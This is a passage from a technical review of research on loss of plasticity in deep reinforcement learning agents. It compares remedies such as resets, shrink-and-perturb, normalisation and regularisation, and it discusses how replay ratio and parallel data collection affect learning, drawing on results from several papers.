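The same fall in learning rate harms an agent that then has to learn something new. In another test, agents played ten games in sequence for 20 million frames each, then went through all ten again. On the second pass, the agent with NaP learned about as well as a fresh network, while ordinary Rainbow did badly in every game. However, the researchers reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule whenever the game changed. An agent learning a single game gets no such signal when its data changes, so it is harder to know when to raise the rate again.

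### Is curvature the common cause?

Lewandowski and colleagues proposed that networks lose plasticity when their loss landscape has fewer directions of curvature. They measured this by the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, using the same 99% rule as for features. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 680,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 460 billion entries. They therefore estimated its rank from the gradients of individual examples.

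A fall in the rank of the Hessian explained the loss of plasticity where other explanations had failed. Across four image benchmarks, the estimated rank fell when plasticity did. With leaky ReLU, updates became larger while learning got worse, so shrinking updates did not cause the decline. A penalty that kept the rank of the network's features high did not prevent the loss of plasticity. With tanh, feature rank fell on a small set of digits, yet the network continued to learn.

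This account is closely related to sharpness, because one very steep direction can lower the effective rank without any other direction becoming flatter. For example, four eigenvalues of 1 have an effective rank of 4. If one of them rises to 1,000, it makes up 99.7% of the total and the effective rank drops to 1. In both accounts, the steepest direction limits the step size, so progress in the other directions is slow.

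Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty based on the distribution of the weights to preserve curvature. It sorts each layer's current and initial weights by size, then compares the two lists. If two weights start at 0.1 and 0.5 and end at 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty is zero, although both weights have moved. The penalty preserved both plasticity and the rank of the Hessian. But it also kept the weights from growing, so the result does not show that plasticity was maintained because curvature was preserved. The researchers acknowledged they did not know what makes a network lose directions of curvature.

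*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that several earlier findings about the Hessian and the weight matrices describe the same collapse, in which most directions lose their curvature. Its new penalty to counter this collapse, L2-ER, matched or outperformed existing methods on image tasks and in reinforcement learning.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) present evidence in *PLASTIC* that sharpness is not the only cause. They tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which reduces sharpness directly. Before each update, SAM finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most. It then calculates the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. This favours solutions where nearby weights also have a low loss.

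| Method | Atari-100k | DeepMind Control Suite, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.258 | 213 |
| SAM | 0.325 | 278 |
| Resets | 0.343 | 514 |

The scores are interquartile means over ten runs. The difference between SAM and resets is small on Atari, where the confidence intervals overlap, but large on the control tasks. Klein and colleagues point out that the agents with resets did better than those with SAM despite having much sharper loss landscapes. This suggests that sharpness is not the only problem, but it does not show that sharpness is unimportant, because resets also remove inflated value predictions.

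Lee and colleagues suggest that SAM and resets address different kinds of change. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they added the images to the training data in 100 stages. In another, they reassigned the labels of whole classes 100 times, so that every cat image might change from class 3 to class 4. SAM helped mainly with new images, and resets mainly with new labels. An agent faces both kinds of change, so a smoother landscape may solve only part of its problem.

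### Why ordinary training may not repair the damage

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* proves that further training sometimes cannot move a network from bad weights to better ones. It describes sets of weights that act as traps, because the gradient at any point in such a set leads only to other points in that set.

Saturated units get stuck because their incoming weights get no gradient. Redundant units can also get stuck. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they give the same output for every input and receive the same gradients, so every update changes them in the same way. They remain copies whatever the new task is, and a layer of 512 units made up of such pairs can do no more than a layer of 256.

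To test this, a network was trained, widened with copied units, and then trained further. With both plain gradient descent and Adam, the wider network behaved like the original. Adding noise to the gradients or using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, allowed the copies to become different. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start this process. The copies also became different in vision transformers, a more complex design, but they did not move far apart.

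The theorem explains why redundancy can persist, but the researchers deliberately created the exact copies in these experiments. In a network that starts from random weights, two units may become very similar without being identical, and training can still separate them, though perhaps slowly.

Wu and colleagues offer another reason for slow learning in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, which also contains their analysis of the neural tangent kernel. Suppose that an agent keeps all its experience and fits its network as well as possible after each episode. At that point, the gradient on the old data is zero. When episode k arrives, it makes up only 1/k of the data, so the new gradient is

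(1/k) × (gradient on the new episode) + (effect of changed targets)

New experience has a weight of 1% after 100 episodes and 0.01% after 10,000. If the targets have not changed, the gradient at the start of each round keeps shrinking, and the network may take longer to leave flat regions of the loss landscape.

Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, chooses recent transitions more often. Each transition has the weight

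max(w_min, 1 − age / T)

where age is the number of steps since the agent collected the transition, and T and w_min are settings. With T at one million steps, a transition that is 250,000 steps old has a weight of 0.75. The method improved SAC, Double DQN and another actor-critic agent called TD3 on simulated robots and Atari games.

The 1/k result applies to the whole gradient only when the targets are fixed, which is true at the last step of an episode but rarely elsewhere. The dilution also stops once a replay buffer is full and starts discarding old transitions. Recent experience may help simply because it is more relevant to the current policy, so better scores do not prove that small gradients were the cause.

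### From large targets to poor performance

Klein and colleagues combine several of these findings into a possible chain of causes for agents that learn values. Large-mean targets that keep changing produce large, unstable gradients. These make the weights grow, which sharpens the loss landscape and causes other problems, such as saturated units. Together, these problems lower the agent's performance. The evidence is stronger for some links than for others:

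| Proposed link | Evidence | Correlation alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing, large-mean targets → large gradients | With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a jump in the targets enlarges it | No |
| Large gradients → growing weights | The two often occur together | Yes |
| Growing weights → sharper landscape | Sharpness tends to rise with the size of the weights | Yes |
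| Sharper landscape → lower performance | SAM reduces sharpness and improves scores, but resets improve them more | No, but the results are mixed |

Large gradients are a doubtful cause of weight growth in agents that use Adam, because Adam's steps stay about the same size under a steady gradient, however large that gradient is. The effect is more plausible just after a sudden change, or when overestimated values feed back into their own targets and the errors keep growing. In normalised networks, weights can also grow without large gradients, because each step is at right angles to the weight vector and so lengthens it.

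Some effects don't require every step in the chain. Even fixed targets can damage the features directly if their mean is large. In normalised networks, growing weights slow learning by lowering the effective learning rate, and the NaP experiments show this by intervention.

How much weight growth matters seems to depend on the agent. Lyle and colleagues report that weights grow considerably in Rainbow, and they based their sixtyfold cut in the learning rate roughly on the average growth across games. But in C51, a related agent, they found that the weights grew only modestly on the game Seaquest and stayed several orders of magnitude below the size that had caused trouble in the image tasks.

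## Which remedies restore learning at a fixed network size?

Dead units, poor features, large weights and runaway predictions can all stop an agent from learning, and they often occur together. Among the remedies, resets replace weights, penalties limit how far weights can drift, and normalisation rescales either a layer's weights or its outputs. Most comparisons measure the agent's score rather than its plasticity, so a remedy can produce the highest score for reasons largely unrelated to plasticity.

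### Replacing weights, fully or in part

A full reset replaces weights with new random ones, as in the first experiments on the primacy bias. Researchers usually reset the entire network in simulated robot control, where networks are small. On Atari, they keep the early convolutional layers and reset only the last layers, where, according to Klein and colleagues, most of the plasticity loss occurs.

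Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams devised for warm-started image networks, replaces every weight only in part. Agents use it as a weighted mix:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × fresh random weight

With α = 0.8, mixing an old weight of 2 with a fresh weight of 0.1 gives 1.6 + 0.02 = 1.62. If training didn't change the weight between mixes, five mixes would reduce the old weight's contribution from 2 to about 0.66. α has to be low enough to make the network easier to train but high enough to preserve what it has learned.

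Juliani and Ash also tested a soft version, which applies the mix after every update with 1 − α set to one millionth. A weight that receives no gradient then takes about 693,000 updates to shrink by half. The random parts largely cancel out over so many updates, leaving a spread about 0.07% of that of fresh weights. At this setting, the soft version therefore mostly shrinks the weights slowly.

### Pulling weights towards zero or towards their starting values

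L2 regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

loss + λ × sum of (weight)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regularisation towards the initial weights, also called L2 Init or regenerative regularisation, replaces zero with the value that each weight had before training:

loss + λ × sum of (weight − initial weight)²

Suppose a weight started at 0.3 and has grown to 0.5. L2 regularisation pulls it towards zero with a strength proportional to 0.5, while a penalty on distance from the initial weights pulls it towards 0.3 with a strength proportional to 0.2. If the current task doesn't depend on this weight, L2 regularisation takes it to zero and the other penalty returns it to 0.3. Weights close to zero can slow learning, whereas the initial weights are known to support it. Klein and colleagues note that L2 regularisation often interferes with training in agents that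 learn value functions, even when it keeps the weights small.

### Limiting how much a layer can stretch its input

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The normalised matrix can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, which helps prevent exploding gradients.

Spectral normalisation divides every singular value by the largest, so their ratios stay the same. Singular values of 8, 1 and 0.02 become 1, 0.125 and 0.0025, and the largest is still 400 times the smallest. *SingularClip* argues that this imbalance slows learning because gradients almost vanish when they pass through directions with small singular values. It tests this by giving networks initial weight matrices with a few large singular values and many tiny ones, while keeping the overall size of the weights constant.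 Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits.

Their remedy periodically moves every singular value into a fixed range, which is 0.25 to 4 in the reinforcement learning experiments. The values in the example become 4, 1 and 0.25, so the largest is 16 times the smallest. The result is the closest matrix to the old one that satisfies this limit, so the network should lose less of what it has learned than in a full reset.

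### Why does layer normalisation work?

Researchers agree that layer normalisation often helps, but they have at least four explanations for it.

Layer normalisation helps partly by keeping units active. Suppose three units have sums of 2, 4 and 6, and a sudden change of targets lowers each sum by 10. Without normalisation, a ReLU would turn the new sums of −8, −6 and −4 into zero, and all three units would stop responding. Layer normalisation centres and rescales the sums to −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both before and after the change, so the third unit stays active.

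The second explanation is that normalisation passes some gradient to dead units through their neighbours. Klein and colleagues cite work on transformers (the networks behind language models) that found most of the benefit came from these gradients rather than from the centred values.

A third possibility is the gradual fall in the effective learning rate as the weights grow. Normalize-and-Project removes this decline, so it has to replace it with a learning rate schedule.

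Fourth, layer normalisation limits the critic's predictions. Without the learned scale and offset that researchers usually add, the normalised values of a layer with n units form a vector of length √n, and a ReLU cannot lengthen it. A prediction is a weighted sum of these values, so apart from the bias it cannot exceed √n times the length of the output weight vector. With 256 units and an output weight vector of length 2, the limit is 16 × 2 = 32, however unfamiliar the state or action. Without this limit, a critic can assign huge values to actions the agent has never tried, and bootstrapping then spreads the error.

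Bordne and Biedenkapp provide some support for the fourth explanation. In their noisy control tasks, layer normalisation mainly prevented values from diverging, and networks still lost some plasticity. All four effects could operate together, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Sixty-four versions of SAC

The broadest comparison comes from Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They sorted nine methods into three groups:

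- Methods for critics that overestimate values, including clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower prediction.
- General network regularisers: layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and weight decay.
- Methods for plasticity: full resets, CReLU and sharpness-aware minimisation.

Each version of SAC used one method or none from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions. The researchers trained every version ten times on each of 14 tasks at replay ratios of 2 and 16, for a total of about 18,000 runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven from MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, for example by hammering or pushing them.

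At the high replay ratio, full resets were the most reliable single method across both benchmarks and clearly beat CReLU and sharpness-aware minimisation. In an additional comparison, they also outperformed ReDo, which resets only dormant units. On the Dog tasks, where a simulated dog must trot or run, some runs with ReDo crashed unless the critic also had layer or spectral normalisation.

Layer normalisation was essential on the Dog tasks, where combining it with resets let SAC find good policies. Over four million steps, the best versions performed nearly as well as an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment. Layer normalisation performed very poorly on MetaWorld, where Klein and colleagues describe it as harmful. Spectral normalisation did best on MetaWorld and helped moderately on the control suite. Weight decay did little alone but worked well with resets.

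A possible reason is that the two benchmarks cause different problems. Critics on the Dog tasks had exploding gradients, which layer normalisation reduced. On MetaWorld, large critic weights and large gradients were both associated with low scores, and layer normalisation does not stop weights from growing. This could explain why layer normalisation fails to help on MetaWorld, but not why it makes performance worse.

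Resets, layer normalisation and spectral normalisation also reduced overestimation, and did so better than methods designed for that purpose. When an agent already used resets or a good network regulariser, adding a method against overestimation often lowered its score.

Nauman and colleagues took the settings for each method from the paper that introduced it, so poor settings may partly explain weak results. Their findings also didn't hold for agents that learn from images. With a replay ratio of 1 and three runs per task, combining layer normalisation with resets raised the score from 75 to 167 on a hopping task, but lowered it from 173 to 89 on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, and from 727 to 654 on a running task.

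Adding layer normalisation to resets also lowered the score in Bordne and Biedenkapp's tests with noisy observations. The critic with both methods kept losing some plasticity after every reset, while the critic with resets alone eventually lost almost none. With noisy actions, the order was reversed. The best combination therefore depends on the task and the kind of noise, even for one algorithm.

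### What fails with PPO

Juliani and Ash tested whether remedies designed for off-policy agents also work for PPO. In their changing-maze task, each round used a set of 100 mazes, and they ran each method five times. They compared each remedy with a network that continued training without any remedy and one they reset completely between rounds.

Plasticity injection did worse than no remedy under every kind of change, and resetting the final layer also failed under every kind. Both failed even though the researchers applied them exactly when the mazes changed, timing that an agent would not normally know. Both act only on the output layer, so they may have left the damage in earlier layers untouched. CReLU helped when new mazes replaced or joined the old ones, but not when the researchers rearranged the pixels.

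The remedies that reduced the loss of plasticity were L2 regularisation, regularisation towards the initial weights, both versions of shrink-and-perturb and, less successfully, ReDo. All of them kept the network's weights close to their initial range. Layer normalisation restored performance on the training mazes but not reliably on new ones. After the pixels were rearranged, it did worse on new mazes than ordinary PPO. Adding soft shrink-and-perturb or regularisation towards the initial weights corrected this.

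Soft shrink-and-perturb with layer normalisation was the best combination overall. The ranking was similar on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Across 20 runs per method on Montezuma's Revenge, soft shrink-and-perturb and regularisation towards the initial weights each raised the score of an agent with an exploration bonus.

A later comparison tested DQN and PPO side by side. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, built a grid world in which an agent collects mushrooms but sees only its immediate surroundings. Every 250,000 steps, the rewards for the mushrooms change without warning. All agents had layer normalisation, and the results are averages over 30 runs:

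| Added remedy | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation towards initial weights | Higher reward | Loss of plasticity prevented |
| L2 regularisation | No clear gain | Loss largely prevented |
| Shrink-and-perturb | No clear gain | Loss largely prevented |
| CReLU | Higher reward | Not tested |
| ReDo | Higher reward | Not tested |

The PPO results agree with those of Juliani and Ash. DQN had lost little plasticity to begin with, so its gains came mostly from adapting faster after each change.

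Memory helped more than any of these remedies. When Tang and colleagues gave DQN a running average of its recent rewards, it performed as well as DQN with ReDo. PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, showed no loss of plasticity and outperformed every other learning agent. An agent without memory has to relearn its policy after each change partly because it can't identify which situation it is in. Resets and penalties don't supply that information.

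### The cost of a reset

An agent needs plasticity to learn new things and stability to keep what it can already do. A full reset temporarily removes all stability, because the fresh network acts almost at random and its score collapses until it has relearned from the replay buffer. In a game the only loss is time, but a robot or a vehicle could do damage. Without a buffer, the network may not recover its old skills at all.

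Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, avoid the collapse by training two networks in turn:

1. The first network acts and learns, while the second only learns from the experience that the first one collects.
2. After a fixed interval, the second network takes over.
3. The first network gets fresh random weights and learns in the background until the next switch.

For SAC with a replay ratio of 1, the networks switch every 100,000 steps. A freshly reset network therefore trains for 100,000 updates before it chooses any action. An earlier method, Reset Deep Ensembles (RDE), also resets its networks one at a time, but it chooses actions by a weighted vote that can include a freshly reset network.

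The following scores are average returns over a full run of a million steps, so each collapse lowers them. Each is a mean of ten runs on a task from the DeepMind Control Suite:

| Task | Replay ratio | SAC | Full resets | RDE | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1 | 614 | 527 | 595 | 656 |
| Cheetah | 4 | 534 | 618 | 597 | 719 |
| Hopper | 1 | 157 | 154 | 188 | 216 |
| Hopper | 4 | 205 | 248 | 277 | 313 |
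| Quadruped | 1 | 377 | 568 | 608 | 618 |
| Quadruped | 4 | 241 | 686 | 715 | 702 |
| Walker | 1 | 568 | 615 | 457 | 646 |
| Walker | 4 | 652 | 722 | 721 | 725 |

At a replay ratio of 1, full resets lowered the score on Cheetah. At a ratio of 4, they improved the score on every task and nearly tripled it on Quadruped. AltNet's confidence interval lay entirely above that of ordinary SAC in six of the eight comparisons, above that of full resets in five, and above that of RDE in only two. Its lead over RDE is also uncertain because the paper gives two different scores for RDE on Walker at a ratio of 1, 457 and 643. AltNet's main advantage over RDE is that its performance doesn't drop suddenly.

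AltNet trains two networks, so it needs about twice as many updates as SAC at the same replay ratio. It did about as well with two smaller networks whose total size matched SAC's, so extra capacity doesn't explain its scores. Extra updates don't seem to be enough either, since SAC remained behind AltNet on Hopper even at replay ratios of 8 and 32.

AltNet still depends on old experience. On Quadruped, cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 lowered the score, and so did stopping the resets after 400,000 steps. But Maheshwari and colleagues got good results with PPO, which has no replay buffer, by training the background network on the same fresh experience as the active one. On the simulated Ant, the only task they tested with PPO, AltNet reached nearly twice the score of ordinary PPO over ten million steps, while PPO with full resets collapsed.

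*Calibrated Partial Resets* addresses the same trade-off by pulling every unit part of the way towards fresh weights, with a harder pull on units with small gradients. Units with gradients at or below their layer's average get the maximum pull. A unit 10% above the average gets about a third of that, and a unit 20% above gets about 8%.

In their 400-million-step walking test with PPO and changing friction, the researchers defined a collapse as a drop in return of at least 8,000 that lasted four million steps. Their method had no collapses in 15 runs, while every other method, including ordinary Adam, shrink-and-perturb, continual backpropagation, ReDo and ReGraMa, had at least one. Replacing a few units completely can therefore also destabilise an agent, even though it changes far less of the network than a full reset.

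### Do general-purpose methods win?

Klein and colleagues conclude that general-purpose regularisation tends to beat methods designed specifically for plasticity. They base this partly on six successful methods that combine several remedies. Four include layer normalisation, three include full resets and two include L2 regularisation. These counts reflect which remedies researchers choose to combine and don't measure how much each one contributes.

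The head-to-head studies support the claim against some specialised methods. With PPO, plasticity injection failed and CReLU was unreliable. With SAC, ReDo did worse than full resets. But whether general methods win depends heavily on which methods count as general. Full resets were a response to the primacy bias, and Nauman and colleagues classed them as a plasticity method. Regularisation towards the initial weights, the only remedy that helped both DQN and PPO in the mushroom world, was also designed to preserve plasticity.

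Specialised methods can also bring gains beyond those of general ones. In the mushroom world, ReDo and CReLU improved a DQN agent that already had layer normalisation, while L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb did not. Klein and colleagues themselves write that targeted resets do much better than untargeted ones on tasks where plasticity loss is severe. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, the new method had the highest average score on sequences of MetaWorld tasks (0.231, against 0.199 for shrink-and-perturb) and simplified Atari games (75.6 against 61.1). These comparisons had only five runs each, and researchers who test their own method tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals.

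The evidence suggests that remedies which act on the whole network are more dependable across tasks than those which repair only the output layer or the dormant units. Klein and colleagues advise starting with layer or spectral normalisation and adding shrink-and-perturb if that isn't enough. The MetaWorld results are a good reason to compare the agent with and without layer normalisation first.

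## Can more updates or more data make up for it?

Researchers can try to compensate for an agent that learns poorly from its experience by raising the replay ratio, which means making more updates on the experience it already has, or by collecting more fresh experience for each update. Extra updates suit a physical robot, where every step takes time and causes wear, while a simulator can produce fresh data quickly by running thousands of copies of a task at once. Extra updates tend to speed up the loss of plasticity, whereas fresh data seem to slow it.

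### Why high replay ratios used to fail

At a replay ratio of 16, an agent makes 1.6 million updates over 100,000 environment steps. With batches of 256 and a buffer that keeps every transition, it trains on each transition 4,096 times on average, compared with 256 times at a ratio of 1.

Some extra updates help. When Maheshwari and colleagues raised SAC's replay ratio from 1 to 8, its performance improved, but at 32 it was much worse.

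D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, explained this limit by arguing that each update reduces the network's ability to learn and generalise. At a high replay ratio, meaning many updates per environment step, the network loses that ability before the agent has collected enough experience. At a ratio of 16, a network makes 160,000 updates in the first 10,000 steps, while at a ratio of 1 it would take 160,000 steps to make as many and would have 16 times as much experience by then.

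### Resetting more often

D'Oro and colleagues scheduled resets by the number of updates, so an agent with a higher replay ratio resets more often. In the nnabla-rl library, their version of SAC resets every 2.56 million updates by default. With that setting, an agent with a replay ratio of 32 would reset every 80,000 steps, while one with a ratio of 1 would finish a million-step run without resetting.

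Each new network starts with a larger buffer than the last. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025), which used the method to choose a series of experiments, compares this to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

Using resets, D'Oro and colleagues trained agents with about ten times the usual number of updates, and scores improved significantly on Atari-100k and the DeepMind Control Suite. Later work extended the approach to teams of agents. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a method, MARR, that reaches a replay ratio of 50 by periodically applying shrink-and-perturb.

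Fresh experience still mattered. *Thread by Pierluca D'Oro* (2023), a social media summary of the work, describes making 100 updates between steps as close to a mix of offline learning and ordinary learning from new experience. The researchers could move some of the updates to a phase with no new data, but not too many, and even a tiny amount of new experience made a difference. This is probably because stored data can't correct the value of an action the agent has never tried.

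As in the earlier experiments, the success of resets doesn't show whether lost plasticity or inflated value predictions had held the ordinary agents back.

### Protecting the critic early in training

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied DrQ-v2, an agent that learns control from images. DrQ-v2 normally uses data augmentation, which means it trains on randomly altered copies of the images. The researchers trained it with and without augmentation, and with and without resets.

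Resets helped a great deal without augmentation, but with it they helped only slightly and sometimes did harm. Augmentation alone worked better than resets alone, and on the Cheetah Run task it beat six other remedies, including layer normalisation, weight decay and CReLU. If resets help by restoring plasticity, these results suggest that augmentation had already preserved most of it.

DrQ-v2 has an actor, a critic, and an encoder that turns each image into a compact description. Ma and colleagues measured the share of active units in each part to locate the damage. In the encoder and the actor, this share changed in much the same way with or without augmentation, but in the critic, augmentation restored it almost to the level of a fresh network.

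Two more experiments pointed to the critic. When the researchers froze a pretrained encoder's weights, augmentation still made a large difference, so it does not work mainly by improving the encoder. They also trained agents for a million steps without augmentation, then turned it on and used plasticity injection to add fresh weights. Performance improved significantly when they added these weights to the critic.

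The timing of augmentation also mattered. Turning it off did no harm once the critic had recovered from its early loss of plasticity, but turning it on late did not rescue an agent that had trained without it. Ma and colleagues call the early loss of plasticity irrecoverable, which seems too strong because giving the critic fresh weights still helped after a million steps. They attribute the early damage to rapidly changing TD targets based on a small amount of low-quality experience.

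With a fixed replay ratio, DrQ-v2 improved slightly when the ratio went from 0.5 to 1 and got worse at higher values. Adaptive RR instead keeps the ratio low at first and raises it later. It starts at 0.5 and checks the critic's share of active units every 50,000 steps. When the share changes by less than 0.001 between checks, it raises the ratio to 2. On Quadruped Run, this happened between 550,000 and 1.2 million steps, depending on the run.

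The following scores are averages over five runs of two million steps:

| Task | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2 with resets | Ratio 2 with ReDo | Adaptive RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 828 | 793 | 885 | 873 | 880 |
| Walker Run | 710 | 709 | 749 | 734 | 758 |
| Quadruped Run | 579 | 417 | 511 | 608 | 784 |

Adaptive RR was clearly best only on Quadruped Run, and resets did about as well on the other two tasks. On 17 games from Atari-100k, the mean normalised score was 0.423 at a replay ratio of 0.5, 0.351 at a replay ratio of 2 and 0.558 with Adaptive RR.

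The share of active units is an imperfect measure of plasticity, because networks can lose plasticity while their units stay active. But here it only has to indicate when the early phase has ended.

### Runaway values as a rival explanation

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) questioned whether high replay ratios fail because the network overfits its early data. They repeated priming, a test from the work on the primacy bias. A SAC agent collects 1,000 random transitions, makes up to 100,000 updates on them without new data, and then continues training normally. In the original test, primed agents seemed unable to learn at all. Hussing and colleagues found that primed agents could still learn on a simple task, Finger-spin, but longer priming delayed them more.

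During priming, the critic's predicted values became enormous, even for the states and actions in its training data. A network that had only overfitted would have predicted those values correctly. Hussing and colleagues proposed a different sequence of events:

1. To form a TD target, the agent uses the action that its actor would choose in the next state. This may be an action that does not appear in the data.
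2. If the critic overestimates that action, the target is too high, and no recorded reward corrects it.
3. Training moves the critic's predictions towards the target, which raises later targets as well.
4. Adam's running averages keep pushing the values in the same direction.

To test this, the researchers added a penalty that kept the actor's actions close to the recorded ones during priming. The values diverged much less, although they still grew. The evidence for Adam's role is more preliminary.

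The problem also occurs in ordinary training. On the humanoid-run task at a replay ratio of 32, SAC's values diverged at unpredictable times, not only at the beginning. Hussing and colleagues therefore suspect that values diverge because the data cover too few of the possible states and actions, however long the agent has trained.

Their remedy, output feature normalisation, divides the critic's feature vector by its length before the output layer uses it. With features (300, 400) and output weights (10, 20), the ordinary prediction is 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000. The feature vector has length 500, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8) and the prediction becomes 6 + 16 = 22. The prediction, apart from any bias, cannot exceed the length of the output weight vector, however large the features grow. With this change, primed agents started learning immediately.

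Hussing and colleagues then ran ordinary training on 15 control tasks, with ten runs each. Without resets, SAC with normalised features at 8 updates per step did about as well on average as ordinary SAC with resets at 32. The normalised agent's advantage was greater on the Dog tasks, where it did well with only one update per step while SAC with resets did no better than random play. A reset can't help much if the agent hasn't found useful experience for the new network to learn from.

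Even with normalisation, the agent's average score fell slightly when the ratio rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of this loss, and resetting the critic as well produced the best average. On hopper-hop, resets may have helped by reducing excessive pessimism, which can arise because SAC uses the lower of two critics' predictions. A normalised agent with a single critic did better on that task than one with full resets, but using a single critic made learning unstable in some other tasks.

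These results weaken one of the main arguments for the plasticity account. If an agent fails at a high replay ratio and recovers after a reset, its network may still have been able to learn before the reset but first had to unlearn enormous value estimates. Bordne and Biedenkapp found similar evidence in noisy control tasks.

The two explanations can also overlap. In some primed agents, the values dropped suddenly from very high to very low and the features collapsed. Some never recovered, so runaway values may have caused a lasting loss of plasticity. Ma and colleagues' results are harder to explain by runaway values alone, because plasticity injection at first leaves the critic's predictions unchanged, including any inflated ones. The main cause may differ between agents, since theirs learned from images at a low replay ratio, whereas Hussing and colleagues used SAC with direct measurements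 of the body and far more updates.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) offer a third explanation, overfitting, in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They measure the TD error on validation transitions, which the network does not train on, and choose the form of regularisation that keeps this error low. According to *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, they found that at high ratios, overfitting to the replay buffer was a bigger obstacle than non-stationarity. Hussing and colleagues object that when values diverge, the critic's loss becomes very large on the training data too. Overfitting is therefore a better explanation for critics whose predictions stay within a reasonable range.

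### Predicting the trade between updates and data

Researchers often change the replay ratio while keeping the batch size and learning rate fixed. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that both should fall as the ratio rises. With these adjustments, they could predict how much data an agent would need to reach a given score:

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

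Here D is the number of environment steps needed, σ is the replay ratio, and D_min, β and α are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose that D_min is 100,000, the second term is 200,000 at a ratio of 1, and α is 0.5. The formula then gives:

| Replay ratio | Environment steps | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 16 | 150,000 | 2,400,000 |

In this invented example, the agent can use half as much data if it makes eight times as many updates. It still needs at least 100,000 steps however many updates it makes, so old data can only partly replace new data.

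The best batch size and the best learning rate also followed power laws:

best batch size ≈ (β_B / σ)^α_B

best learning rate ≈ (β_η / σ)^α_η

Smaller batches limit how often an agent trains on each transition. An agent with batches of 64 at a ratio of 4 trains on each transition as often as one with batches of 256 at a ratio of 1. A lower learning rate limits the growth of the weights, which Rybkin and colleagues associate with lost plasticity. They measured both effects but describe the relationships as imperfect. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the batch size and the number of updates, so smaller batches also offset part of the extra computation from a higher ratio.

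Rybkin and colleagues tested three algorithms on 12 tasks: SAC on simulated robots, an agent called BRO on the DeepMind Control Suite, and Parallel Q-Learning on one task with many simulations running at once. The replay ratios in their procedure span a factor of about 16. To check the predictions on the SAC tasks, they fitted the curve without the two ratios that needed the most data, then extended it to those ratios. They did the same for the two ratios that needed the most computation. In a separate test on all three sets of tasks, they left out the two largest combined budgets for data and computation. They report that the predictions were reliable in each case.

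On the SAC tasks, agents that used the batch sizes and learning rates predicted for each replay ratio generally needed less data than agents that kept the settings that worked best at a ratio of 2, and the advantage was larger at higher ratios. Part of the replay-ratio barrier may therefore come from using settings that suit only a low ratio.

Applying the formula to a new task requires small experiments first. The exponents for batch size and learning rate were the same for all tasks in a benchmark, but each task needed its own constants. The study also kept each network's size fixed and did not examine how often to reset at different ratios. It is not yet known whether the curves continue over much wider ranges.

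### Fresh data from parallel environments

PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes, so its main way to use more data is to collect larger batches. Batch size is the number of parallel environments times the number of steps in each. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) varied both on ten Atari games, with 100 million steps in total and five runs per setting.

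PPO usually collects a batch of 1,024 transitions by running 8 environments for 128 steps each. It did better with 128 environments and 8 steps each, at the same batch size. Successive steps in one game look alike, so 128 separate games cover more situations. Larger batches also improved performance, and extra environments helped more than extra steps. The same tendency appeared in two ProcGen games and three simulated robot tasks.

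Fresh data could also offset the harm from heavier reuse. PPO normally makes four passes over each batch. Increasing this to eight lowered performance, but doubling the number of environments eliminated the decline.

Some of this benefit may come from making fewer updates. The total number of steps was fixed, so doubling the batch size halved the number of batches, from about 98,000 to 49,000. If PPO splits every batch into the same number of minibatches, eight passes with twice as many environments take as many updates in total as four passes in the usual setting. The comparison between 8 and 128 environments is better evidence that variety in the data matters, because the batches were the same size.

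As the number of environments increased, networks had higher feature rank, fewer dormant units, smaller weights and fewer extreme gradients. More environments also reduced the performance collapse that occurred when the actor and critic used separate networks. These measurements fit the idea that varied data protect plasticity, but none directly tests how well the network can learn something new.

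The benefit was much smaller for PQN, an agent that collects data as PPO does but learns action values from TD targets. Adding environments slightly improved some of the measurements but barely raised its scores. Mayor and colleagues suspect that the loss function explains the difference. If so, more data may be less helpful for agents whose targets depend on their own predictions.

### Does more data prevent the loss?

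More data does not reliably prevent loss of plasticity. Double DQN on Phoenix and PPO on changing ground both seemed to lose plasticity while they were still collecting new experience. A longer stream of data also means more updates and more changes in what the network has to learn.

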